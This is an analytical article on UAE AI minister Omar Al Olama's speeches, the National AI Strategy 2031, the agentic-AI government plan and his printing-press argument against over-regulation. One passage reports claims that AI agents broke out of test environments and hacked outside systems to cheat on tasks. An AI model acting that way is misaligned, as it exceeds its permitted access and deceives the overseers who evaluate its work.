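# Omar Sultan Al Olama's talks and interviews on AI strategy and governance in the UAE

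## The office, the national strategy and the first interviews, 2017 to 2022

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He joined the federal Cabinet in October 2017, aged 27, as the world's first minister for artificial intelligence (AI). The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the most powerful. Its leaders have made AI a national priority, and Al Olama has explained and defended that policy in speeches, onstage conversations and interviews since his appointment.

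In July 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to his remit. In 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, he also became Director General of the Prime Minister's Office and of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. The UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* lists him as chair of several bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council and the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. He is also vice-chair of the World Governments Summit, the yearly meeting of governments and companies in Dubai.

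### What he can decide

As a minister of state, Al Olama has a seat in the Cabinet, but the title does not by itself show how much he controls. The UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* lists his official duties as improving government performance with AI, raising the digital economy's share of national output and promoting remote work. In his first years he had modest means of doing this. His AI Office brokered partnerships with companies and universities, trained civil servants, paid for some pilots and helped other ministries adopt AI. The Council he chairs looked for places in government where AI could be useful. This work was mostly coordination, and in 2022 he described his job as working with other governments and the private sector.

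Officials senior to Al Olama make the largest decisions. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a plan to move half of the government's work to AI agents. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, gave the directive, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president, oversees the plan, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. When the Prime Minister reviewed progress in May, Al Gergawi briefed him. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* lists Al Olama among those present.

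Individual emirates also act on their own. Abu Dhabi has a separate programme with OpenAI to make its government rules readable by AI. The emirate matters even more for compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the country's largest data-centre projects, including Stargate UAE. When Al Olama speaks about chips and data centres, he is largely speaking for a policy that other people run. The Cabinet's long list of his posts includes none at G42, and his one listed tie to an Abu Dhabi AI institution is a seat on the advisory board of MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university.

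Many reports of his remarks should be read with caution because they come from the organisers of the events where he spoke or from media with ties to the state. The business school IMD published *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019) about a speech at its own event, in which he blamed the region's decline on its neglect of the printing press. The newspaper Al Bayan covered his July 2026 speech at the United Nations with copy from WAM, the state news agency. The paper belongs to Dubai Media, whose website uses a UAE government domain. Remarks reported in Arabic are paraphrased.

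### The National AI Strategy 2031

The government launched its first AI strategy in October 2017, the month Al Olama was appointed, according to the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It announced the main elements of a fuller plan at the Dubai summit in February 2018. The Cabinet adopted that plan in April 2019, at a meeting covered in Gulf News' *Shaikh Mohammad Bin Rashid chairs Cabinet meeting for AI strategy 2031*. The full text was published as the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, with a foreword by Al Olama. The strategy sets out eight objectives for making the country one of the world's leading nations in AI by 2031.

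| Objective | Main measures | Figures attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | A "UAI" brand, with a seal of approval for safe and verified AI | None |
| 2. Strengthen priority sectors through AI | Pilot projects that the government funds or brokers | Up to AED 335 billion in extra output |
| 3. Develop a fertile ecosystem | A network of experts, a start-up accelerator, incentives for foreign firms | Possible support from an existing AED 2 billion innovation fund |
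| 4. Adopt AI in government services | National challenges with funding and data for the best ideas; a council to find uses | None |
| 5. Attract and train talent | Free public courses; training for graduates and officials | A third of science and technology graduates each year (2,000 students); all senior officials |
| 6. Bring in leading research | A virtual institute, visits by "key thinkers", an open digital library | None |
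| 7. Provide data and infrastructure | Shared data in a common standard, held securely | None; the starting point was 537 open datasets |
| 8. Ensure strong governance and regulation | A review of national rules, expert roundtables, an intergovernmental panel on AI | None |

The government chose five priority sectors. Energy, logistics and tourism were established strengths. The government chose tourism partly because its economists saw a possible gain of AED 136 billion across services and trade, and hoped that AI developed for tourists would spread to other customer services. They put the possible gain at AED 91 billion in resources and utilities and AED 19 billion in logistics. The other two sectors were healthcare, where the government hoped to lead in a few niches such as rare diseases, and cybersecurity, which it regarded as a strategic necessity.

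The figure of AED 335 billion, about $91 billion, is a ceiling rather than a forecast. The government's analysts calculated it industry by industry, assuming that each would automate as far as the technology of the time allowed. It equals 26% of output. The consultancy PwC estimated that AI would add AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030, or 13.6%. The two sums are similar but do not confirm each other, because the percentages imply an economy of about AED 1.3 trillion in the government's case and about AED 2.6 trillion in PwC's. The government itself called the similarity almost a coincidence.

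Under the objective on talent, the government estimated that 43% of existing work activities in the UAE could be automated, and that this might affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration and government, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. It added that these predictions might be wrong because they relied on American job descriptions.

Governance is the last of the strategy's eight objectives. The government grouped it with talent, research and data as a foundation for the rest. Officials would run pilots in industry and public services, see what went wrong, and turn the lessons into guidelines. There is a good case for this approach, since few governments in 2018 had any experience of regulating AI, and rules tested on a working system are likely to be better than rules written in the abstract. But it depends on somebody being willing to stop a pilot or fault it, and the strategy does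 little to ensure this. The same Council, chaired by the minister whose job is to promote AI, was to find new uses for AI in government, review ethics and data management, and oversee the whole strategy. The seal of approval, the only instrument for checking companies' products, belongs to the first objective, on the country's reputation. Objective 8 contains no independent regulator and no penalties.

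Al Olama wrote in the foreword that being the country best prepared for AI meant "proactively changing the world first", which involved much more than passing laws in response to change.

### Three early interviews

Al Olama's first reported remarks as minister came within hours of his swearing-in, on a panel in Abu Dhabi for the Zayed Future Energy Prize. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported them in an article by Langton, *Artificial intelligence can help humanity, UAE's new minister says*. He said that people saw AI as either utopia or dystopia, but that existing AI was "very narrow" in what it could do. He did not believe the world would "see the negative any time soon", and said the kind of dangers Stephen Hawking had warned about were a long way off. In the meantime, he said, AI could offer a "quick win" on climate change by helping people use, distribute and store energy more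 efficiently.

This was a fair description of AI in 2017, when a typical system did one task, but a poor guide to what was coming. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now handles a very wide range of tasks, and Al Olama's own government plans to let such systems make decisions. On harm, "any time soon" gives no date, and he may have meant only threats to humanity. If he meant harm in general, he contradicted himself within five years, when he told an interviewer in 2022 that recommendation algorithms shut people into echo chambers, with effects that could take generations to reverse. He gave no figure that could now be used to check his claim of a quick win on the climate.

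By September 2019 the Cabinet had adopted the strategy, and Al Olama's tone was more competitive. In an interview at the UAE's mission to the United Nations in New York, he told Al-Monitor, a news site on the Middle East, that the country had to "take the lead" and did not need to wait and be "followers in the AI revolution".

Whether it has done so depends on the measure, and he named none. The strategy gives some baselines. The UAE then ranked 35th in the world for investment in research and development, and it had 537 open datasets, compared with 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada. The Dubai Media Office mentioned the 2031 strategy in its April 2026 announcement but gave no newer figure for either. The government can point to a series of firsts, beginning with Al Olama's own post. These show that it moved quickly, but they are weaker evidence of leadership as the strategy defined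 it, which was building AI at home and exporting it. Objective 7 of the strategy also treats data as the scarce resource and does not cover compute, which has since become central to the country's plans.

He gave his fullest early interview to Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, at the Dubai summit on March 29, 2022. He spoke mostly about how a government should make rules when technology moves quickly. He argued that companies go where governments welcome them, so a state that regulates only "with the stick" will lose them. He proposed constant dialogue as the remedy.

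He gave the data protection law as his example. He said officials first invited companies to help draft an outline, because these had already paid millions to analyse privacy laws around the world. Officials then put out an open call asking the public what was missing. The UAE Cabinet counts the law among his initiatives, but the account of how it was drafted is his own. If his account is accurate, the consultation was wide, though companies helped to shape the outline before the public commented on it.

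He also said laws should be easier to change, because a policy is "not the word of God". He pointed to the RegLab, a "regulations laboratory" that issues legislation with an expiry date. The government might pass a six-month rule for self-driving cars, then bring everyone back to decide whether to make it permanent, amend it or start again. The logic is sound, since an expiry date forces a review that a busy government would otherwise put off. But he named no rule that had lapsed or changed in this way, so the interview doesn't show how well the approach works in practice.

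His evidence that dialogue works came from the pandemic. The head of the World Health Organization warned the 2018 summit of a coming pandemic, and the UAE convened a forum on the subject the next year. As a result, Al Olama said, the country had a playbook ready when COVID-19 arrived. He cited Bloomberg's ranking of countries' resilience, which put the UAE first, as "a perfect justification" for constant dialogue. The ranking is hardly a perfect justification, because a few minutes later he also mentioned the UAE's young population, its small size and its modern infrastructure, any of which could explain much of the result.

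### The strategy in 2026

The UAE's AI policy now centres on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A chatbot might explain how to renew a licence, whereas an agent could check the documents, query another department's records and issue the renewal. On April 23, 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and directors general would be judged on how well and how fast they adopted it.

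The government has since announced several steps. The newsletter Middle East AI News reported a first group of four working agents in May and 90-day sprints from June in which 50 federal entities were to build their own. In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop to open the project's strategic track, which extends it from transactions such as tax auditing to policymaking, as ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September, the government introduced a Cabinet adviser that is itself an AI, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). On November 25, the Cabinet approved an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform described in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

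In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan (2026) listed the new strategy's targets and reported that a first group of 17 partners was joining the platform. The government wants to train 80,000 federal employees and at least halve the time it takes to carry out operations and draft strategies. It also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90% and run at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure.

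All of these are targets. None of the announcements gives the share of government work that agents now do, the hours they have saved or how often they make mistakes. Officials have applied the 50% target variously to sectors, services, operations, processes and tasks, without saying how they count them or what makes one "converted". An agency could reach half by automating many small procedures and leaving the difficult ones alone, and a minister whose assessment depends on speed has a reason to do so. The deadline is also unclear. Two years from the first announcement ends in April 2028, but in late November 2026 officials were still saying "within two years".

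It is also unclear how much the agents will do alone. In April Sheikh Mohammed spoke of systems that act "without human intervention", but by August the project's motto was "Human leads, AI enables". These are compatible if people set the goals and review the results, but the announcements do not specify which decisions need an official's approval.

A second project applies AI to lawmaking. Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026) reported that Al Olama presented it at the United Nations in July 2026 as the world's first AI-supported legislative system and said it would make lawmaking faster and better. He gave no figures for laws drafted or time saved. The project fits his 2022 remark to Deseret News that governments must move at least as fast as the trends around them.

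On June 14, 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, headed by Al Olama and reporting directly to the Cabinet. It combines his AI Office with the Emirates Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). Al Olama thus gained control of government data platforms and digital services, which his old office could only advise on or support. Al Gergawi kept the taskforce for the 50% target. The authority's duties include developing AI legislation and increasing AI's contribution to the economy, so Al Olama is responsible for both.

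## The case against over-regulation

Al Olama does not oppose regulation in general. In April 2025 he called himself "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" (Abbas, 2025, *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*). In the same speech he said the country aimed to become a centre for developing AI quickly, not for regulating it. To explain why governments should hold back, he often uses historical examples, especially the printing press.

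### The printing press argument

He told the story at length on November 28, 2023, at the Fortune Global Forum, a business conference in Abu Dhabi (Hetzner, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, 2023). In the Middle Ages, the Islamic world led in scholarship and developed algebra. Gutenberg's press then made books cheap in Europe in the 1450s. The Ottoman Empire rejected the press in 1515, under Sultan Selim I, and it stayed banned in the Middle East for 200 years.

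Al Olama gave three reasons for the sultan's ban on the printing press. Calligraphers told the sultan that they would lose their jobs. Religious scholars said people would print fake versions of the Quran and corrupt society, a fear Al Olama compared to today's worries about misinformation. The sultan's top advisers admitted that they did not know what the technology would do, and proposed to ban it, watch what happened elsewhere and then reconsider. The region lost its place as a centre of learning. Governments now hear the same fears about AI, and he argues that they risk a similar decline if they give in to them.

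Al Olama had told the story of the Arab world's printing press ban for years. In Oxford Business Group's *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for a 2020 report on Abu Dhabi, he said every civilisation had welcomed the press except the Arab world, which banned it for 200 years. In his keynote for IMD, he dated the region's lead from 813 to 1455 and gave only one motive for the ban, the fear of fake religious texts. "Today we are still paying the price," he said. In 2023 he added two more motives, lost jobs and fear of the unknown, which make the parallel with AI much closer.

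### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Ottoman sultans probably did not ban print, at least not in the way Al Olama describes. In a prize-winning article, *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz compared the known cases of Ottoman printing with what historians had written about them. She traced the story that two sultans banned print to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and historians made standard in the twentieth. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she concluded that the available sources do not support a ban. She argued that European scholars had wanted an explanation for what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

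There is some evidence of resistance. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an old European report that the Ottomans would not print their holy books because these "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed". That fits the religious motive in Al Olama's story, but it is an outsider's account of reluctance and mentions no decree. Pearse also relays the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that another early reference concerns limits on non-Muslims printing in their Muslim rulers' language. So there may have been restrictions, even if there was no general ban.

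Other well-known facts fit the story badly. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1515 Selim did not yet rule Egypt or Syria, which he conquered over the next two years, so an order from him could not have stopped printing in Cairo or Damascus then. The empire reached the height of its power after 1515, under Selim's son Suleiman, rather than going into decline.

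The best test of the argument came in 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press for books in Turkish, except religious works. According to Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his decree and predicted that books would "become numerous". But books remained scarce. Müteferrika printed from 1729 to 1742, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the following century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread soon after the sultan gave it his support.

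Part of the explanation is that the region already had a working book trade. Schwartz's dissertation, *Meaningful Mediums*, studies Cairo, the first Ottoman city to develop a lasting print culture. Cairo had a long-established manuscript industry when the government began printing there in the 1820s, and commercial presses followed in the 1850s. On the podcast series *History of Science, Ottoman or Otherwise*, Schwartz discussed how print spread slowly and haphazardly, as an extension of existing ways of making books. The script probably mattered too. Arabic letters join and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needed far more pieces of type than for Latin letters.

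In *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, Schwartz also objects to the usual question of why the Ottomans failed to print. She argues that historians took Europe's experience as their starting point. Those who ask the question assume that print would have changed Ottoman society as it is supposed to have changed Europe's. Al Olama's claim about decline depends on that assumption.

### How much of the argument survives

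Printing did spread late in the Middle East, taking off only in the nineteenth century, whereas it was common in Europe from the early sixteenth. Al Olama could therefore make a weaker claim, that a society may suffer if it adopts an important technology centuries after its rivals, but this would no longer be an argument about regulation. If readers were content with manuscripts and type was expensive, lifting a ban would have done little, whereas skilled printers, money and more readers would have helped. The history fits the UAE's spending on AI training and pilot projects better than a call for light rules.

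Even if the ban was real, it would show only that banning a useful technology for two centuries does great harm. Most rules on AI instead require a company to test a product, disclose something or keep a person in charge of a decision. Europe, the success in his story, also regulated print heavily. Rulers gave favoured printers monopolies, England required a licence to publish for much of the seventeenth century, and the Catholic Church kept a list of forbidden books. Many of these rules were bad, and print spread anyway. Because the story compares a ban with regulated use, a government cannot use it to decide how strict its rules should be.

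The story contains a good argument that doesn't depend on the Ottoman example. Governments may be too cautious for too long, because people whose jobs are at risk complain, while nobody can point to the inventions that a ban prevented. This is a reason to review rules often, as Al Olama's sandbox is meant to do. Even the sultan's advisers, as he describes them, gave fairly sensible advice, but they made the mistake of waiting 200 years to reconsider it.

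The argument is weaker where a harm cannot be undone. A scholar can answer a false edition of a book with a correct one, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. A short delay may be justified if AI can cause large-scale harm before anyone has time to respond. Most people who want stricter rules believe it can, and the comparison with the printing press does not help settle whether they are right.

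### Britain's early motor cars

Abbas reported that in the April 2025 speech Al Olama also reminded his audience of the over-regulation of Britain's car industry in the 1800s. He was presumably thinking of the Locomotive Act of 1865, often called the Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and at first required someone to walk ahead with a red flag.

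The analogy with Britain's early law on road vehicles is better than the one with the printing press, because it concerns a real rule that fell short of a ban. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, some 20 years before the first practical petrol cars, and did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. The law probably held back early British car-makers while French and German firms moved ahead. But Britain later built a large car industry, so the damage did not last as it does in the printing press story. The harm came from keeping an old rule in force after the technology had changed, which supports updating laws quickly rather than having few of them.

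### What he favours instead

Al Olama would rather regulate particular uses of AI than the technology as a whole. In November 2023 he told Al-Monitor that trying to regulate everything called AI was like trying to "boil the ocean" and would not work. He worried that fear played too large a part in public debate. He said governments should not isolate AI out of fear, but should not let optimism blind them to its effects either.

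Few governments have tried to regulate all of AI at once. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, places many of its duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are harder to fit into Al Olama's approach of regulating by use because the same model may write a letter, diagnose a patient or search for weaknesses in a bank's software. A regulator who looks only at the uses that companies declare will miss what else the model can do.

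He also wants officials to understand AI before they write rules for it. At the IMD event he said the UAE had launched a programme to train 100 of them, and at the Fortune forum he said governments should be discussing how to train their staff to regulate well. He added that policymakers must make sure companies competing to stay in business do not sacrifice the public to progress. These duties give the state a substantial role, but he described a smaller one in September 2024, when he told technology founders in Dubai that "technocrats and bureaucrats like myself" would not determine the future of AI and that "our job is to enable you", as Combs reported in *Dubai's tech experts, not technocrats will decide AI's future, says minister*. Yet in the same speech he said future generations would thank or blame "us" for what the technology is allowed to do. The difference is partly due to audience,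 but an official whose job is to enable companies will find it harder to refuse their requests.

For workers he proposes "three Rs": reskill, retool and retire. Those whose jobs disappear would train for jobs that still need people, those who keep their jobs would get tools and training to do more with AI, and those too old to retrain could retire early. He argues that people would then feel they had a choice instead of having change forced on them. He evidently takes the calligraphers' complaint seriously, and would rather compensate workers than protect their jobs by banning the technology. This answer is reasonable, and better than any in his story about the sultan.

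The early retirement plan also lacks detail. At the forum Al Olama gave no budget, retirement age or number of places. The plan suits citizens best. Most people who work in the UAE are foreigners, and early retirement would offer them little because their right to live there usually depends on a job and the state pension scheme generally does not cover them.

### The CNBC interview

By October 2026 his tone towards AI companies was sharper, though his view of regulation had changed little. In a CNBC interview, which Al Bayan reported in Arabic on October 8, he said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop. He called its position "cautious optimism" and thought the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic.

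The interviewer raised recent leaks and security breaches at AI companies. Al Olama replied that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do and how much effect they have. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out doomsday scenarios.

Al Olama's claim that people exaggerate AI's abilities, as Al Bayan reported it, is hard to test because he did not say which abilities or who exaggerates them. His 2017 description of AI as "very narrow" was fair at the time but soon went out of date.

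Events that summer also count against his argument. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published three weeks before the interview, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, cited reports that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tasks. He also cited reports of an AI-powered cyber capability that could affect a billion people. He concluded that voluntary promises by AI companies were a start, but that safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

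Nguyen also wrote that there was a "not insignificant" chance that AI could destroy humanity. Al Olama ruled doom out, and Al Bayan reported no argument for doing so. He could fairly reply that Nguyen described a chance and did not predict doom, but that would not justify ruling it out. Even if today's models cannot cause a catastrophe, more capable ones might.

If AI systems were much less capable than people think, as he claims, it would also be rash for his own government to give them half its work within two years.

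His remarks about the word "lab" were more original. AI developers call themselves labs, he said, which makes them sound like non-profit bodies that work for the public good and bear no responsibility, when in fact they are businesses seeking revenue. He is right that a scientific-sounding name can make a company seem more disinterested than it is. He concluded that the debate should be about holding these companies accountable, not about whether the technology is dangerous. But a court or regulator can't decide how careful a company should have been without some idea of how dangerous its product was. According to Al Bayan's report, he did not say who would hold the companies to account or what the penalties would be. The UAE is also a business partner of some of these companies, including OpenAI.

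### Binding and voluntary rules in the UAE

Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE already has forward-looking rules that do not restrict innovation. He said no other country applies such rules, and that they keep AI from getting out of control or spreading misinformation. His claims are stronger than the official texts support.

The main binding law is Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, on personal data. It lets people object to automated decisions that have legal consequences for them or seriously affect them. As issued, it does not apply to government bodies that process personal data, so a resident could not use it to challenge a decision by a government AI agent. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own civil laws, has had binding rules since 2023 for autonomous systems that process personal data.

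The broader statements on AI are voluntary. The government's 2024 charter on developing and using AI lists 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but sets no penalties. The UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025) is a discussion paper from a meeting at the World Governments Summit, where experts debated whether developers should release basic AI technology openly, how far systems should be able to explain their decisions, and how to share the benefits fairly. In the foreword he signed, Al Olama asks what responsible AI means and who defines it.

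None of these texts requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They may discourage some misuse of personal data, but they cannot ensure that AI stays under control. His new federal authority has the job of developing AI legislation, so he can now propose the accountability he called for.

### Trust before wider powers

A week after the CNBC report, Al Olama said that AI must earn trust, through accountability and oversight matched to the risk, before it gets broader powers to make decisions (Ibrahim, *Omar Al Olama*, 2026). He also announced that the government would monitor its AI agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia.

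This position is sensible and more careful than "no brakes". An agent that has renewed thousands of permits with few mistakes has given officials some reason to trust it with harder cases. But on the same day, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported his statement that agents would deliver 50% of federal services within the next two years, with human safety and quality of life as priorities. Nobody can know in advance when an agent will have earned trust, so officials can keep to that condition only if they are prepared to miss the deadline. Ministers whom the government judges on speed may be unwilling to miss it.

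## International rules for AI

Al Olama wants few broad rules on AI in the UAE, but he has called for international ones since at least 2023. The two positions are compatible. If companies go where governments welcome them, as he argued in 2022, a country that restricts AI on its own will lose business, but companies can't escape a rule by moving if it binds every country. It is harder to say what such a rule would cover and why the most powerful countries would accept it.

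A photograph published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, shows Al Olama speaking at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on November 1, 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US, China and the UAE, signed a declaration there. They agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but took on no binding duties.

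Three weeks earlier he had told a conference in Dubai, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." His reason, reported in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023), was that a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model. Yet he also said his biggest fear was that governments would take too long to regulate AI, and that 20 years would be too late. Both can be true if countries agree on rules for particular uses or dangers one at a time instead of writing a single treaty on AI.

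At Davos in January 2024, Al Olama said that countries could not regulate AI in isolation, but officials had to educate themselves before they worked together. He said some players were "approaching this with ignorance". GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* reports the discussion, which GZERO produced in partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was on the panel, according to TRENDS MENA's *Global leaders need digital skills for AI management*.

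He is right about silos, because people in Dubai can use a model from California on the day its developer releases it. The advice to learn first is harder to apply, because AI changes faster than officials can take courses on it, so a government could keep learning indefinitely. By October 2024 he was stressing urgency instead. He said that social media was already a problem in 2007 or 2008, and that governments were only now discussing solutions (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*).

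Later that month the UAE Cabinet approved a foreign policy on AI, which his office had drafted with the office of Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024), the government wants international rules that would make countries accountable for any potentially harmful or destabilising AI they develop. It also wants AI tools to have built-in checkpoints that let governments enforce ethical standards.

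This proposal goes further than any of the UAE's own rules on AI. But it holds countries responsible, even though private companies build most frontier models. It also names no body to decide when a country has broken the rules. The checkpoints that let a government enforce ethics through an AI tool would also let it censor the tool, and the UAE tightly controls speech.

### The conversation with Sam Altman

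On February 13, 2024, Al Olama interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who appeared by video at the World Governments Summit. Altman made the main proposals. Abdulla (2024), in *Dubai*, reported Altman saying that if he were the UAE's AI minister for a day, he would hold a one-day conference where experts from around the world would discuss a global system for the most powerful AI. Al Olama replied, "Consider it done; we will do it."

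Altman also proposed that the UAE become a regulatory sandbox, where people try out a technology under supervision before the government writes general rules. He said it was very hard to get regulation right "in a vacuum" (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). Al Olama answered that Dubai had already started such a venture, but that making it truly global would take time.

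Altman's third idea, which he had suggested before, was a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee AI. According to Circuit's *Sam Altman*, Al Olama had also recommended one.

Both men had an interest in the conversation going well. Altman was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture that might cost trillions of dollars, and Al Olama opened with a joke about raising $7 trillion himself. G42 was already an OpenAI partner. Newsday (2024) noted that the discussion did not cover local concerns, including the UAE's limits on speech and allegations of spying against G42. These interests don't make the proposals bad, but Altman was recommending the UAE as a place to work out rules for the rest of the world, and the minister interviewing him had good reason to agree.

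It is unclear whether the one-day conference took place. The UAE has since gained a larger role in the summits that began at Bletchley. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the country will co-chair the next summit with Switzerland and host the following one in 2028. The next summit is scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027, in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

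The UAE already had a sandbox, RegLab, which issues temporary rules. That method suits self-driving cars because a regulator can limit a trial to a few vehicles on certain roads and withdraw permission after an accident. A general-purpose model is much harder to contain. People use it for thousands of purposes, and some of the harms that matter most, such as its effect on what people believe, may appear only when millions use it.

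At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Al Olama said that a European country had banned ChatGPT soon after its release. In the same month, he said, the UAE Cabinet decided to get as many people as possible to use it. The government would restrict it gradually if harm appeared. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026).

This resembles Altman's wish to "give people the future", but it lacks the features that make a sandbox useful. The whole population takes part, so there is no comparison group, and Al Olama did not say what finding would lead to the first restriction. Neither RegLab nor the ChatGPT policy is the global test site Altman had in mind.

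### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, helps countries use nuclear technology for energy and medicine, and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. A country that accepts its safeguards declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, install cameras and seals, and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. The agency cannot punish a country itself, but if the figures do not match, its board of 35 governments can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

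The system works mainly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to trace. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps check what they were running.

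The comparison is much weaker after training, because a finished model is a file that people can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because experts have not agreed on an amount of compute or a test score that marks a model as dangerous. UN News (2025) quoted Sully, a supporter of AI regulation who used to work for the organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear testing. He said that AI-guided weapons, unlike nuclear arms, have no forensic signatures, so any rule on them is hard to police.

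The nuclear system also rests on a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The UAE accepted a strict version in a 2009 agreement with the US, in which it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It then built a nuclear power station at Barakah under IAEA safeguards. An AI agency could similarly offer countries that accept inspections access to advanced chips and models. Because the UAE has already made one such deal, Al Olama could argue for another with some authority.

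But the five officially recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. If an AI agency gave the leading powers a similar exemption, it would miss most of the danger, because companies in the US and China develop nearly all frontier models. Without one, those countries would probably refuse to join. *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*, from the Organization for World Peace, described a "chilly attitude" towards a UN agency for AI among the permanent members of the Security Council. It favoured narrower agreements, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

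### The UAE as neutral ground

In April 2024, Al Olama spoke at an Atlantic Council event the week Microsoft announced an investment in G42. When asked whether the UAE was siding with the US over China, he did not accept the idea. "Any party being excluded from a global conversation is negative," he said, because "this technology can go sideways". He pointed to the Cold War, when adversaries discussed what they should and should not do with nuclear weapons.

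In New Delhi he extended the comparison to include the UAE. He said that even at the height of the Cold War, countries like Switzerland gave the world a place to discuss what was acceptable, and that the UAE could now be such a place. He also wanted to bring in countries that have had little say, including those of Latin America and the Caribbean. He said only 20 or 25 countries had taken part in the G20 meetings and the Hiroshima process, an earlier effort to agree on AI rules.

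History supports Al Olama's view that talking is valuable. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles, after negotiations in Helsinki and Vienna. Finland had a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union at the time, so a host does not have to be equally close to both sides. But the talks left out nearly everyone else, so Al Olama's model conflicts with his principle that nobody should be excluded. Each superpower also wanted to limit the other's missiles and could count them by satellite, and these advantages are missing in AI.

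The UAE is now far closer to the US than Switzerland was to either side. The day before Altman's appearance in Dubai, G42's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company would scale back its presence in China to satisfy Washington. In New Delhi, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on the same panel, called the US partnership with the UAE a template for many more. The UAE's ambassador in Washington praised the partnership in a May 2026 speech, which the embassy published as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026).

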